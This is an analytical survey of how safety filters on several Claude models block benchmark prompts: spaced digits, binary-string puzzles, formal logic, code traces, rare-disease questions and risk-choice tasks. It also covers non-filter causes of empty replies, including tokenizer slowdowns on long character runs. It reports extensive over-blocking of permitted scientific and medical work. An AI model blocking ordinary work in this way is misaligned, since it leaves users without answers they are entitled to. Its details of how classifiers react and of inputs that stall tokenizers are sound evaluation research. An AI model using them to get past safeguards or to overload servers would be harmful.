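- The blocks could not be concentrated on particular final digits.

The main analysis tested whether the same final digits raised or lowered the share of the model's favorite fruit across different openings. It then shuffled the digit labels within each opening 10,000 times to see how often chance alone gave an equally strong pattern. Fable 5.1 showed a clear pattern (p ≤ 0.0005), and Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. Fable 5.1 chose kiwis in 68% and 72% of its answers after a final 1 or 2, but in 19% to 24% after a final 3, 5 or 6.

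The fourth condition failed because the number of first-round blocks ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the final digit. Desyatirikov recorded the result as inconclusive, as the plan required.

The condition was there because selective blocking can create a pattern the model does not have. Suppose a model would choose kiwis in 50 of 100 replies after a final 5. If a filter removed 30 of the kiwi replies and no others, 20 of the remaining 70 replies, or 29%, would name kiwis. The final 5 would then appear to make kiwis less likely.

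This kind of bias arises only if whether the filter blocks a request is related to the fruit. Within one combination, the prompts were identical except for a random ID at the start, so a filter that used only the prompt would have no direct way to block some fruits more often than others. It would leave fewer answers, which would make the percentages noisier but not biased. The compact run suggests that the filter worked roughly like this, but blocked requests returned no text, so Desyatirikov could not see which fruits were missing.

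### Checks for selection bias

Desyatirikov first compared each combination's block rate with its share of kiwis, adjusted for the opening. If the filter had mainly removed kiwis, heavily blocked combinations should have had a smaller share of them, but the correlation across the 90 combinations was only −0.03. This check would miss a filter that removed kiwis in some combinations and other fruits elsewhere.

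A second check kept only the 73 combinations in which the filter blocked fewer than 30% of requests. The gap between the final digits with the highest and lowest adjusted shares of kiwis was 55 percentage points, compared with 57 in the main analysis, which used the eight openings with the most complete data. Selective blocking would have to be very uneven to produce so large a gap when most replies were not blocked. Removing "I gathered" and "I harvested" did not change the main test result either.

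Uneven sample sizes were another possible problem, because some combinations had 65 answers and at least one had a single answer. Desyatirikov drew 22 first-round answers at random from each combination in the eight better-sampled openings, and repeated this 100 times. The gap was between 50 and 66 points in all 100 draws. The planned test was less stable, and reached p below 0.01 in only 51 of them. Its result also depended on the formula used to estimate random variation, and the other published formula gave p = 0.055 on the full data.

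These checks make it unlikely that the filter created the whole pattern, but they were done after the data had been collected and could not replace the condition that had failed. In the follow-up runs, so many requests with the second forty-digit number were blocked that four openings had too few answers and one combination had none. The runs at 28 and 31 digits also had too many blocks to meet the condition, so Desyatirikov could not complete a search for the shortest number that produced the pattern.

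The strongest evidence against selection bias came in November, after Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked too. Desyatirikov sent it the same prompts as in September. The gap between final digits had grown from 12 to 47 percentage points, and the digits that favored kiwis were largely the same as on Fable 5.1 (a correlation of 0.86). Selective blocking could not have caused this pattern, because there were again no blocks. Haiku 4.5 showed no such change, although Anthropic listed it as watermarked as well.

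Desyatirikov did not send the prompts to Fable 5.1 again in November, so the re-check does not show whether its filter still blocks the spaced digits. The planned result for that model remains inconclusive.

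## Claude models and puzzles made of zeros and ones

A month before Desyatirikov's test, *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, August 2026) reported "cyber" blocks on puzzles made of short strings of zeros and ones. The filter on Claude Fable 5 blocked 16% of the prompts. Unlike the fruit prompts, these puzzles have correct answers, and the researchers also gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, where the filters blocked almost none, so they could tell how much of a low score came from blocks and how much from wrong answers.

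### The task

Each puzzle shows what a small hidden program does to a few inputs, and the model must predict its output for a new one. The programs use five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, and two that open and close a loop. One program in the paper moves right, flips the bit there and moves back. Its output is the stretch of bits it visited, so it keeps the first bit of the input, flips the second and drops the rest. A puzzle based on it could look like this:

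| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 |
| 00 | 01 |
| 110 | 10 |
| 011 | ? |

The first row fits many rules, such as "always write 11". The first two rows fit "flip the last bit", but the third does not, because flipping the last bit of 110 would give 111. The answer is 00.

In the real prompts, each row is a line of text with an arrow between input and output. The rows follow about 235 characters of ordinary English, with a statement that the outputs come from a "fixed hidden program" and an instruction to answer with only a string of bits.

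Each model received each of the 120 puzzles nine times, once with each number of example rows from zero to eight. This gives 1,080 combinations, which the researchers call cells. The main accuracy figure uses only the 120 cells with eight rows.

### Three set-ups with the same prompts

| Set-up | Cells without an answer | Accuracy at eight rows |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 16% | 0.89 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 1 of 1,080 | 0.74 |
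| Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback | 43 of 1,080 (4%) | 0.92 |

These accuracies count a missing answer as wrong. At eight rows, the filter blocked 12 of Fable 5's 120 puzzles, and the model solved 99% of the 108 it answered, so nearly all its lost points came from blocks. Opus 4.8 answered almost everything and lost points by giving wrong answers. Okonkwo and colleagues found a similar contrast on medical questions, where Opus 4.8 had no refusal rate comparable to Fable 5's.

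Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 received identical prompts, but Fable 5 ran at low reasoning effort and Opus 4.8 ran with reasoning effort off, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.74 is not a clean measure of ability.

### Why the blocked puzzles were not a random sample

Ozelim and Zenil also combined the two separate runs offline, keeping Fable 5's answers and using Opus 4.8's for the blocked cells. The merged answers scored 0.91 (109 of 120), compared with 110 of 120 for the live fallback. This suggests that the fallback worked as documented, and that an evaluator who already has both runs can estimate the combined score without a third run.

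Fable 5 had solved 107 puzzles alone, so in the merge Opus 4.8 added only two correct answers on the 12 blocked ones, a result the researchers do not discuss. At its average accuracy, Opus 4.8 would have added about nine, for a merged score of 0.97.

Two OpenAI models had trouble with the same 12 puzzles. The counts below follow from the rounded accuracies in the paper.

| Model | Correct on the 108 puzzles Fable 5 answered | Correct on the 12 blocked puzzles |
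|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 107 | no answers |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 103 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 98 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87 | 2 |

Ozelim and Zenil use the middle column to argue that the filter's removal of hard puzzles does not explain Fable 5's lead. That holds for the 108 puzzles, since Fable 5 outscored the other models on the same set. But the puzzles the filter removed were harder on the whole, so 0.99 probably overstates what Fable 5 would have scored on all 120. Without blocks, it could have scored anywhere from 0.89, if it had failed all 12 blocked puzzles, to 0.99, if it had solved them all.

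### What a fallback model can measure

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) advised Anthropic's API customers to set up Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable 5's filters were "deliberately conservative". The fallback also helps evaluators diagnose failures, because only a filter block triggers it, while the API returns rate limit and server errors from Fable 5 unchanged. When Opus 4.8 answers after Fable 5 has declined, the evaluator knows that a filter blocked the first request and that a Claude model could answer the prompt.

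The response's usage record lists each model that attempted the request. This record is more reliable than the marker the API adds to a reply when it switches models, because that marker is sometimes missing. After a conversation has switched to the fallback model once, the API can send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those requests never reach Fable 5, so they don't test the model or its filter.

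The combined score of 0.92 measures a service made of two models, which may be what a customer wants to know. It is a poor estimate of Fable 5's own ability because it includes Opus 4.8's mistakes on the blocked puzzles.

Other evaluators have faced the same choice. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a set of benchmarks, tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback and recorded a switch to Opus in about 8% of tasks, mostly on science questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a survey of independent tests, Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself and at or near the top with fallback answers included. It ranked significantly lower where evaluators scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also supports fallback models and records "content_filter"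 as the stop reason if every model in the chain declines.

The fallback run left 43 cells empty, and Ozelim and Zenil report that in 38 of them the fallback chain refused as well. This is puzzling because Opus 4.8, run alone, had refused only one of the same 1,080 prompts. If its filter really blocked 38 of them in the fallback run, it behaved very differently in the two runs.

A rate limit is a plausible explanation. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, Anthropic returns the first model's refusal without running the fallback, so both models appear to have declined. The "recommended_model" field distinguishes this case from a refusal by both models, because it contains a model to retry only when the fallback could not run. Ozelim and Zenil do not report this field, so some or all of the 38 cells may be blocks on Fable 5 alone, followed by a capacity problem on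 Opus 4.8.

### How often the same prompt gets the same answer

In the fallback run, Fable 5 received the same prompts again, some hours after the first run. Ozelim and Zenil could compare 898 pairs of answers, of which 86% matched and about 126 differed.

Evaluators usually reduce such variation by setting the temperature parameter to zero, which makes a model's word choice less random. Anthropic's API rejects that parameter on current Claude models. The researchers could not tell whether the changes came from random word choice or from an unannounced update to the service between the runs.

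Answers probably changed less often on the eight-row prompts, which determine the main score. The fallback run solved 110 puzzles at eight rows, and the filter had blocked at most 12 of these in the first run, so the fallback run solved at least 98 of the 108 that Fable 5 had answered in that run. Fable 5 had solved 107 of those 108, and each has only one correct answer, so the two runs gave the same answer on at least 97, or 90%. With fewer rows, several answers may still fit the evidence, so a model can more easily change its guess.

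Even so, a few changed answers could create or hide a difference of one puzzle. The closeness of 109 and 110 supports the merging method but does not show that it is accurate to a single puzzle. The same caution applies to small gaps between models when each has run only once.

Ozelim and Zenil describe 86% as the minimum repeatability of all their Claude results, but they measured it on only one model, and another could be less consistent. (Hosted and local copies of the same open-weight models agreed far less often.) The figure also covers only answers. The paper gives no repeat rate for Fable 5's blocks, so it is unclear whether the filter treats the same prompt the same way each time.

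### Claude Opus 5

Ozelim and Zenil could not test Claude Opus 5 because the filter blocked all 27 queries in a pilot and again on a repeat. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's text) explaining that the queries came from a benchmark made no difference.

All 27 queries were blocked, which is enough to show that blocking was usual. If the queries were independent, a filter that blocks fewer than 89% of such queries would have less than a 5% chance of blocking all 27. These queries can't be used to measure Opus 5's skill at the puzzles, because it answered none of them.

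The result is odd given Anthropic's description. Anthropic states that Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for security flaws in source code. That change makes them more permissive, so one would expect Opus 5's block rate to be similar to Fable 5's 16% or lower. Anthropic may have trained or tuned the two filters differently even though they enforce nearly the same policy.

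### Encoded data or reverse engineering

A cyber filter might react to these puzzles because the strings look like encoded data, which attackers use to hide malicious code. Or the words "hidden program" may suggest reverse engineering, working out how a program functions without its source code. Attackers do this to find flaws in software.

Anthropic's policies make the second reason plausible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "binary-based vulnerability scanning" among the requests that its cyber filters may flag. "Binary" here means a program compiled into machine-readable form. A request to infer a hidden program's behavior from strings of bits resembles such scanning, although it contains no software to attack.

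A filter can block a prompt that does not closely resemble a harmful request. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new cyber filter that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's filters had a wide safety margin, as did Fable 5.1's filter. Ozelim and Zenil probed the providers' services in July, so the new filter was probably in place.

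The filter blocked 35 of the 120 puzzles (29%) at four rows but only 12 (10%) at eight. A row has roughly ten characters, so the longer prompts contained about twice as many zeros, ones and arrows. This is some evidence that the filter didn't simply react to the share of such characters, because it should then have blocked more prompts at eight rows.

The wording alone cannot explain this drop either, because every prompt contains "hidden program". Either the particular strings also mattered, or something changed as the puzzle became easier to solve. Ozelim and Zenil note that the blocks peaked where the evidence was ambiguous. But the evidence is most ambiguous when there are no rows, and their ideal reasoner, which weighs all short programs that fit the rows, already gets 98% of the puzzles right at four rows.

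A third possibility is that the filter was triggered by Fable 5's output rather than the prompt. On a hard puzzle, the model may reason for longer about what the hidden program does, and this could look more like reverse engineering than the prompt does. That would fit the finding that the blocked puzzles were harder for other models, but it is a conjecture. Output token counts for the blocked responses would help test it, since a block before generation leaves the count at zero, but Ozelim and Zenil do not report them.

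Half of the benchmark's puzzles are copies of the other half with every 0 and 1 swapped, which leaves the structure and difficulty the same. If the filter blocked one version much more often than the other, the particular digits would matter. The paper does not use this control, because it does not report blocks separately for each version.

To separate the two main explanations, a researcher would have to change the wording and the strings independently. One version would keep the zeros and ones but attribute them to a rule instead of a hidden program. Another would keep the original wording but replace the bits with ordinary words. If the blocks disappeared in only one version, the element changed in that version would be necessary for them. If they disappeared in both, the filter would be reacting to the combination.

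Ozelim and Zenil did not run this test on Claude. They tried different wordings on five open-weight models, but only to see whether the scores changed, and they ran those models on local machines without Anthropic's filters. They also tried a system prompt on Opus 5, but it left both the phrase "hidden program" and the strings in place, so that trial can't show which explanation is right either.

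## Blocks that follow notation, subject or word order

Ozelim and Zenil could not separate the effect of a text's appearance from the effect of its meaning. Four other studies from 2026 help separate the two because their prompts differ in notation, subject or word order. A filter that reacts mainly to unusual character statistics should let ordinary English through, but in three of the four studies, filters blocked a great deal of it.

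### The same puzzle in symbols and in prose

Eisner's logic puzzles provide the best evidence that notation can matter. A program creates a small hidden world of variables and rules and checks that the rules allow exactly one solution. It then presents that world in several versions. Most hide the rules in documents, with or without a stated question, but one gives the variables and rules directly.

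In one puzzle, a damaged page implies that whenever "the crate mark read Halden, the watch rotation read 4". The same rule in formal notation is V1 = Halden ⇒ V5 = 4, where V1 is the crate mark and V5 is the watch rotation.

The benchmark has 120 families of five puzzles. Claude Opus 5's filter blocked all 120 formal versions and 56 of the 480 prose versions (12%), for a total of 176 puzzles. Both kinds of puzzle came from the same families and required the same kind of structured answer, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

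This result fits the character hypothesis, since formal notation has more symbols, digits and very short names than a story. But the formal version also removes the story, is probably shorter, and looks more like a computer program. Analysts use similar lists of constraints to work out which inputs make a program behave in a certain way, and a filter trained to spot hacking might react to that resemblance. Eisner would have needed a version that listed the same bare rules in plain English to separate these explanations. The paper gives no policy categories for the blocks.

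Symbols were not necessary to trigger Claude Fable 5.1's filter. It blocked all but 15 of the 600 puzzles, so it blocked at least 465 of the 480 prose versions, or 97%. These prompts contained short English sentences about invoices, photographs and harbor fees. Some stated the question openly, so the filter was not reacting only to the instruction to find a hidden task.

The filter on Claude Fable 5 blocked 206 puzzles, and the one on Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 155. Either total could include all 120 formal versions, but Eisner breaks down the blocks by notation only for Opus 5. If these two filters also blocked every formal version, they blocked 18% and 7% of the prose versions, respectively.

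Claude Haiku 4.5 and nine models from other companies answered all 600 puzzles, which rules out malformed prompts as the cause.

### Code, games and long audits

In *GlobeBench*, a model sees a record of actions and the software's responses, then predicts the response to one more action. Four Claude models accounted for all 3,696 filter blocks. The other 16 models tested, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, had none.

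Block rates depended heavily on the subject. Fable 5.1's filter blocked 374 of the 526 code items (71%) but 11 of the 334 game items (3%). For Claude Opus 5.5, the numbers were 295 code items (56%) and 53 game items (16%). The code items involve command shells, databases and software repositories. More than half of the game items are text adventures, and others use board games such as Connect Four.

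The filters may have reacted to text about computer systems, since 99.4% of all the blocks carried the "cyber" label. But Desyatirikov's meaningless digits received that label too, so it does not settle the matter. Commands and database records contain more punctuation and invented names than a text adventure, and a filter that used only character statistics could produce a similar split.

The pattern is less consistent when the other three domains are included. *GlobeBench* reports the number of missing answers in each domain, nearly all caused by filter blocks. All but one of the missing answers came from the four blocked Claude models, so the rates in the table are the number of missing answers divided by four times the number of items.

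| Domain | Items | Answers missing on the four Claude models | Items with the widest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 526 | 79% | 66% |
| Dialogue | 193 | 65% | 84% |
| Math and science | 198 | 64% | 87% |
| Enterprise software | 381 | 53% | 40% |
| Games | 334 | 24% | 44% |

The last column gives the share of items in which an action changes things not named in it. Nearly all of these items are long audits, which are artificial records of hundreds of actions that end with a request for a detailed report. In one audit, the task is to determine which requests to change a resource the system should allow, given votes with different weights.

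The cyber filter's high rates for dialogue and for math and science are surprising, because the dialogue items are customer-service conversations and the science items include simulations of pendulums and epidemics. But both domains consist mostly of audits, which may read like a security system's records. The largest group of items in the benchmark, 224 of them, tests whether the software refuses actions that a user has no permission to take.

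Subject still seems to matter apart from this. Audits make up similar shares of the games and enterprise software items, yet the four models missed more than twice as many answers on the enterprise items. Breaking down the blocks by both domain and item type would make this comparison much stronger.

Prompt length is another possible explanation, since the median prompt had about 27,000 tokens, measured on GPT-6 Astra. The researchers recorded how many turns back the answer-determining event occurred. This number rises closely with prompt length, and the table splits the items at 40 turns.

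| Model | Blocked, up to 40 turns | Blocked, more than 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Opus 5 | 40.7% | 72.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 40.9% |

Length alone therefore does not explain the blocks on the two newer models. Even for Fable 5 and Opus 5, the effect of length is uncertain, because most of the long items are audits and few of the short ones are.

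Most blocks returned no text, but 24 included part of an answer, 21 of them on Opus 5.5. In those 24 cases, the model's output may have triggered the block.

### Medical questions in plain English

Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions in July 2026. The questions were all in English, and none used spaced letters or bare symbols. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if the API reported one or if the reply contained certain stock phrases.

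| Question set | Content | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Symptoms of rare diseases | 1,115 of 1,122 (99%) |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 71 of 171 (42%) |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 222 of 1,273 (17%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 305 of 2,450 (12%) |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with images | 32 of 400 (8%) |
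| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Mostly X-rays and other scans | 0 of 429 |

Opus 4.8, its predecessor Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the text sets.

RareBench is the most extreme case. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms by name and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Every refusal was a filter block that returned no text. The prompts look very different from a row of spaced digits, although a list of symptoms is not quite normal prose and long medical terms may split into more tokens than everyday words.

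The original prompt cast the model as a clinical decision support system. The researchers resent the 1,115 blocked cases with a neutral prompt stating only that a patient had these features, and the filter still blocked 1,011 of them (91%). The researchers did not retry the original prompt, so some of the other 104 cases might have passed on a second attempt even with the original wording.

The type of disease had a clearer effect. RareBench combines four collections of cases, and all the prompts have the same form:

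| Collection | Cases sent | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% |

The paper presents these as results for the original prompt, but they add up to 1,011, the number of blocks under the neutral prompt. The blocked RAMEDIS cases that the researchers reviewed were mostly severe inherited disorders of metabolism in children, such as phenylketonuria. The HMS cases that were not blocked were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, such as lupus. Both sets of cases are lists of medical terms in English, so such a large difference in blocking is probably due to their content.

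Disease type does not predict every block. LIRICAL has three cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder. Fable 5 answered two, and the filter blocked the third. The symptom lists presumably differed, so particular terms or combinations of them may have triggered the block.

Okonkwo and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations, some of them too quickly. They concluded that terms related to early death in the symptom lists did not matter, after the filter blocked all 621 cases with such a term and 494 of the 501 without one. But all seven cases that got through had no such term, which would happen only about 0.3% of the time if the terms made no difference. The test could hardly have shown a large effect, because almost nothing got through in either group.

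Their check on the length of the symptom lists was weaker still. It compared 23 blocked cases with only two that got through.

The exam questions are a better test of whether subject affects refusals, because the filter let most of them through. In MedQA, 92% of the refusals were on questions from Step 1 of the US licensing exam, which covers basic science. Calculating from the published percentages gives about 205 refusals by Fable 5 on 679 Step 1 questions (30%) and 17 on 594 questions from the later, more clinical steps (3%). The split was almost the same for MedXpertQA's image questions, with refusals on about 20 of 70 basic-science questions (29%) and 12 of 330 others (4%).

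Within each set, both kinds of question are multiple-choice and in English. Their vocabulary and character distribution differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of seven to ten times. The content is a simpler explanation, since a filter meant to stop biological weapons could react to pharmacology or antibody structure. This is an inference, because the paper does not report the policy category of the blocks. In PathVQA, the researchers found no pattern in the content of the refused questions.

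Opus 4.8 did not take over any of the 1,945 questions that Fable 5 refused, and Okonkwo and colleagues treat this as a departure from Anthropic's release documentation. But their paper does not mention setting up a fallback, so the lack of a switch to Opus 4.8 is weak evidence that some other safeguard caused the refusals.

### The same options in a different order

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measures how willing models are to take risks. Each prompt offers a choice between a sure result and a gamble with two equally likely results. The researchers vary the sure result over many calls to find the point at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure result. They present each choice in both orders, because some models favor whichever option comes first.

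In one task, the model plays an AI system that must choose between two sets of rules. One set lets it make a fixed number of decisions without human review, such as 45 out of every 100. The other is a gamble that allows either 80 or 10. Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the fixed number came first.

The effect of option order is the strongest evidence in the four studies against a filter that relies only on character statistics. Reversing the options moves whole sentences and swaps the labels A and B, but the prompt keeps nearly the same letters, digits and spaces. The number of tokens and their entropy should barely change either. A filter that measured only these properties would have blocked about the same share of prompts in both orders.

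The order may matter because, when the gamble comes first, the prompt opens with an AI system that may gain much more freedom from human review. A filter might instead react to the model's reply, which could also depend on the order. Mikaelson and colleagues could not investigate further because the API returned no reason with the refusals.

The subject of the choice mattered as well. The researchers ran 21 tasks, of which eight used abstract tokens and 13 described a realistic situation:

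- When Opus 5.5 chose for itself, with tokens that had no stated use, it refused every call.
- When it chose for a human, it refused 69% of the calls, and fewer once the tokens were worth money.
- The token tasks with the fewest refusals were those in which it chose for another AI system.
- Among the realistic situations, it refused 70% of the calls about AI systems and 33% of those about human affairs, such as medicine or farming.

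The token prompts differ by only a few sentences, so their character statistics are probably similar. A filter aimed at AI systems that seek resources or freedom for themselves might produce some of this pattern, but it would not explain why the choice for a human led to more refusals than the choice for another AI.

The researchers also sent gambles with no story, which contained little besides numbers and a short instruction. Opus 5.5 refused up to 33% of the calls for some combinations of amounts, and neither the average payoff nor the gap between the two outcomes explained which combinations these were. Similarly, Desyatirikov found that changing one digit affected how often the filter blocked a request to Fable 5.1.

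A request for reasoning may have contributed to the blocks. In the published examples, several models put their explanations between tags labeled "reasoning", so the prompts for those tasks probably asked for this format. A filter could mistake such a request for an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. But the request alone could not explain the effect of word order, because prompts in both orders would contain it.

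Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 received the same prompts and refused none, in 17,750 and 18,150 calls respectively. The prompts therefore did not trigger every filter Anthropic ran on its recent models.

### Different blocks on newer models

Several models appear in more than one study, and which of them blocks more varies from test to test. If their filters all measured how unusual a text looks and differed only in strictness, a stricter filter would block more in every test.

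| Model | Eisner's puzzles | *GlobeBench* | Risk choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 34% blocked | 80% blocked | not tested |
| Fable 5.1 | 98% blocked | 41% blocked | not tested |
| Opus 5 | 29% blocked | 64% blocked | none refused |
| Opus 5.5 | at most 1.5% blocked | 41% blocked | up to 100% refused, depending on the task |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the share of software items blocked fell by half, while the share of puzzles blocked almost tripled. The drop for software items fits Anthropic's claim of 60% fewer false positives, but the puzzle results show that blocks can increase sharply on a particular kind of text even when the average falls.

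Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differ even more clearly. Opus 5's filter blocked every puzzle in formal notation, yet the model answered all the risk questions. Opus 5.5 answered 591 of the 600 puzzles, including at least 111 of the 120 formal ones, but refused many of the risk questions, which were in plain English. Two filters that ranked text on the same scale of strangeness could not produce both results, whatever their thresholds, so they must have reacted to different features of the text.

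Eisner's paper appeared in September and Mikaelson and colleagues' in November, so Anthropic could have changed Opus 5.5's filter in between. Such a change would explain why the same model did well on one test and badly on the other, but the new filter would still have to react to something other than strange characters.

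## Server errors and empty replies that need no filter

The zeros-and-ones puzzles that triggered Claude Fable 5's filter also got many empty replies from other models. A hosted copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, returned nothing on 52% of calls, while a local copy always answered. A wrong prompt format, an output limit, a slow tokenizer or an overloaded server can look much like a filter that reacts to strings of bits, so a tester who saw only the hosted results might suspect a filter.

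### Hosted and local copies of the same model

Ozelim and Zenil ran several open-weight models both through a provider's API and on local machines. The two copies of each model had the same weights and received the same prompts at temperature zero. The accuracies in the table cover only prompts that both copies answered.

| Model | Empty replies, hosted | Accuracy, hosted | Accuracy, local | Identical answers |
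|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 52% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45% | 0.65 | 0.36 | 34% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0.18 | 0.47 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 36% |

For gpt-oss-20b, whether the hosted or local copy scores higher depends on how empty replies are treated. If empty replies count as wrong, the local copy leads by 0.27 to 0.24, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.085). On the prompts that both copies answered, the hosted copy leads by 0.50 to 0.24. For MiniMax-M2.7, the paper gives only the second comparison.

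Hidden reasoning could explain both the empty replies and the higher accuracy. If only the hosted copy reasoned before it answered, it would solve more puzzles but run out of output tokens more often. Its empty replies should then fall on the hardest puzzles. They apparently did not, since the rounded accuracies imply that the local copy solved about 30% of the prompts that hosted gpt-oss-20b left unanswered, compared with 24% of the others.

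The local copies could answer, so the fault lies somewhere in the hosted service. It could still be a filter, because a filter run by the host would not affect a local copy. The finish reasons of the empty replies would help to tell whether a reply was blocked or reached the output limit.

The hosted and local copies of the Gemma models returned no empty replies, but their answers differed on most prompts, and the local copies were more accurate. The way a provider runs a model can therefore change its score even when no replies are empty.

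### Wrong templates and answers that end too early

A chat model learns to answer text in a particular format, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The serving software adds these markers to the user's prompt using a pattern called a chat template. If the template is wrong, the model receives the question in an unfamiliar format and may answer badly or stop before writing anything. If it stops, the request still succeeds, but the reply is empty.

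Ozelim and Zenil tested five open-weight models with a bare template. Accuracy fell from between 0.26 and 0.46 to between 0.00 and 0.11 for the four models that had used a different template. It stayed the same for phi-4, which already used the bare one.

A template fault can also make a model look better. In an early local run of Gemma 4, the serving software returned almost equal probabilities for every possible next symbol. The study scores how closely these probabilities match those of an ideal reasoner, so an even spread scores better than a confident wrong guess. After the template fault was fixed, Gemma 4 was among the models farthest from the ideal.

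The study included 49 API entries, each a model or combination of models as served by one provider. Six of them returned empty replies on 53% to 99.9% of answer calls. Ozelim and Zenil attribute the empty replies to broken templates or truncated output and leave these six entries out of their accuracy results. The 42 API runs they used to analyze errors had 1,269 empty replies, or about 3% of calls.

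Some models also tend to stop too early. In another of the study's tasks, models predicted a program's output one symbol at a time, choosing 0, 1 or stop. Stopping before the first bit was never correct, but the median model gave it a probability of 0.44, and some gave it 0.99. Ozelim and Zenil suspect that the habit of ending a chat turn carries over into these predictions, but they did not test this.

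If a model needs longer to work out what broken-up text says, it could also reach its output limit before it answers. Empty replies would then increase with the fragmentation rate, even without a filter.

### Tokenizers and long runs of one character

The texts that slow down or crash tokenizers are usually long runs of one character with no spaces. Most current tokenizers work in two stages. First, a regular expression (a search pattern) cuts the text into chunks that roughly correspond to words. Then byte pair encoding splits each chunk into its smallest units and repeatedly joins neighboring units, following a ranked list of pairs, until no pair on the list remains.

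A simple program searches the whole chunk again before each step. A chunk of n characters has n − 1 neighboring pairs, and each step removes one, so the program makes at most this many comparisons:

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

A five-letter word needs at most 10 comparisons, while 1,000 letters in a row need up to about 500,000. If spaces separate those 1,000 letters, each chunk contains only a space and a letter, and the whole text needs about 1,000 comparisons.

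In *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, Jiang and Gong (2026) timed tokenizers on long strings of the letter a. The running time of tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, grew roughly with the square of the string's length. With OpenAI's O200K vocabulary, long strings caused a regular expression error before byte pair encoding started.

dzhulgakov, in *Extremely slow (quadratic) tokenization speed for a sequence of dashes*, reports the same problem in Harmony, the library that formats text for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Harmony took 0.56 seconds to process 16,384 dashes and 2.2 seconds for twice as many. A tokenizer from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, processed the longer string in 0.014 seconds. If Harmony's time kept growing at that rate, a million dashes would take about 35 minutes.

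Such a delay can affect other users too. ztimothy96 (2026) reports in *fix(harmony): run render_for_completion in thread pool to unblock event loop* that one very long repetitive prompt could block vLLM, a popular program for serving models, for minutes. vLLM ran the Harmony tokenizer in the same loop that handled all incoming requests, so other requests had to wait. If a benchmark sends its items in parallel, one strange item could make ordinary items time out. In March 2026, ztimothy96 proposed running the tokenizer separately, but a project member asked whether another change had already made this unnecessary.

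In llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, long runs of one character caused a crash. nhs000 (2026) fixed this for the Qwen2 models' tokenizer in *unicode : add custom Qwen2 regex handler to fix segfault on long input*. According to the commit message, the regular expression code called itself repeatedly during a long match. A run of about 43,000 As exhausted the memory reserved for such calls. The crash stops the whole program, so a user would see a broken connection and no error code. Llama 3's pattern differs from Qwen2's only in how it handles digits, but llama.cpp already had separate code for it.

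Developers have known about these weaknesses for years. *Add possessive quantifiers to avoid catastrophic backtracking* (l0rinc, 2024) fixed a crash in tiktoken that occurred when its regular expression tried too many possible matches. *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models* (Willison, 2024) relays a warning that someone could overload a service by sending it a string of 100,000 characters.

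Tokenizer faults are a poor explanation for the failures on spaced text. The DeepSeek-V3.2 tokenizer that Jiang and Gong tested first splits text with a regular expression, which leaves only very short chunks in fully spaced contracts. The repeated digits in Desyatirikov's early prompts were far too short to cause such a fault, since Harmony showed almost no delay up to about 1,000 dashes. Jiang and Gong did not test a Claude tokenizer, but the stop reason "refusal" rules out a tokenizer fault for Desyatirikov's blocked requests.

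### Timeouts and overloaded servers

A request can time out because the prompt is long, the answer is slow to generate, or the server is busy. The user may see any of several error codes, and the same code can have different causes. The table uses Anthropic's error list, Google's *api errors* for the Gemini API, and Google Cloud's *api errors*.

| Provider | HTTP code | Causes the provider lists |
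|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 500 | Internal fault, or a time limit reached before the response starts |
| Anthropic | 504 | Timeout during processing |
| Anthropic | 529 | Temporary overload |
| Google, Gemini API | 499 | The user's program closed the connection early |
| Google, Gemini API | 500 | Unexpected internal error, for example because the input is too long |
| Google Cloud | 500 | Overload, or a fault in another service it depends on |
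| Google Cloud | 504 | The request missed its deadline |

Code 500 is especially easy to misread as a reaction to strange text. Spacing out the letters of a long document can push it over a length limit, and the Gemini API may then return a 500 "internal" error. None of the filter blocks described so far had a recorded code of 500, so this code makes a filter less likely but does not rule one out.

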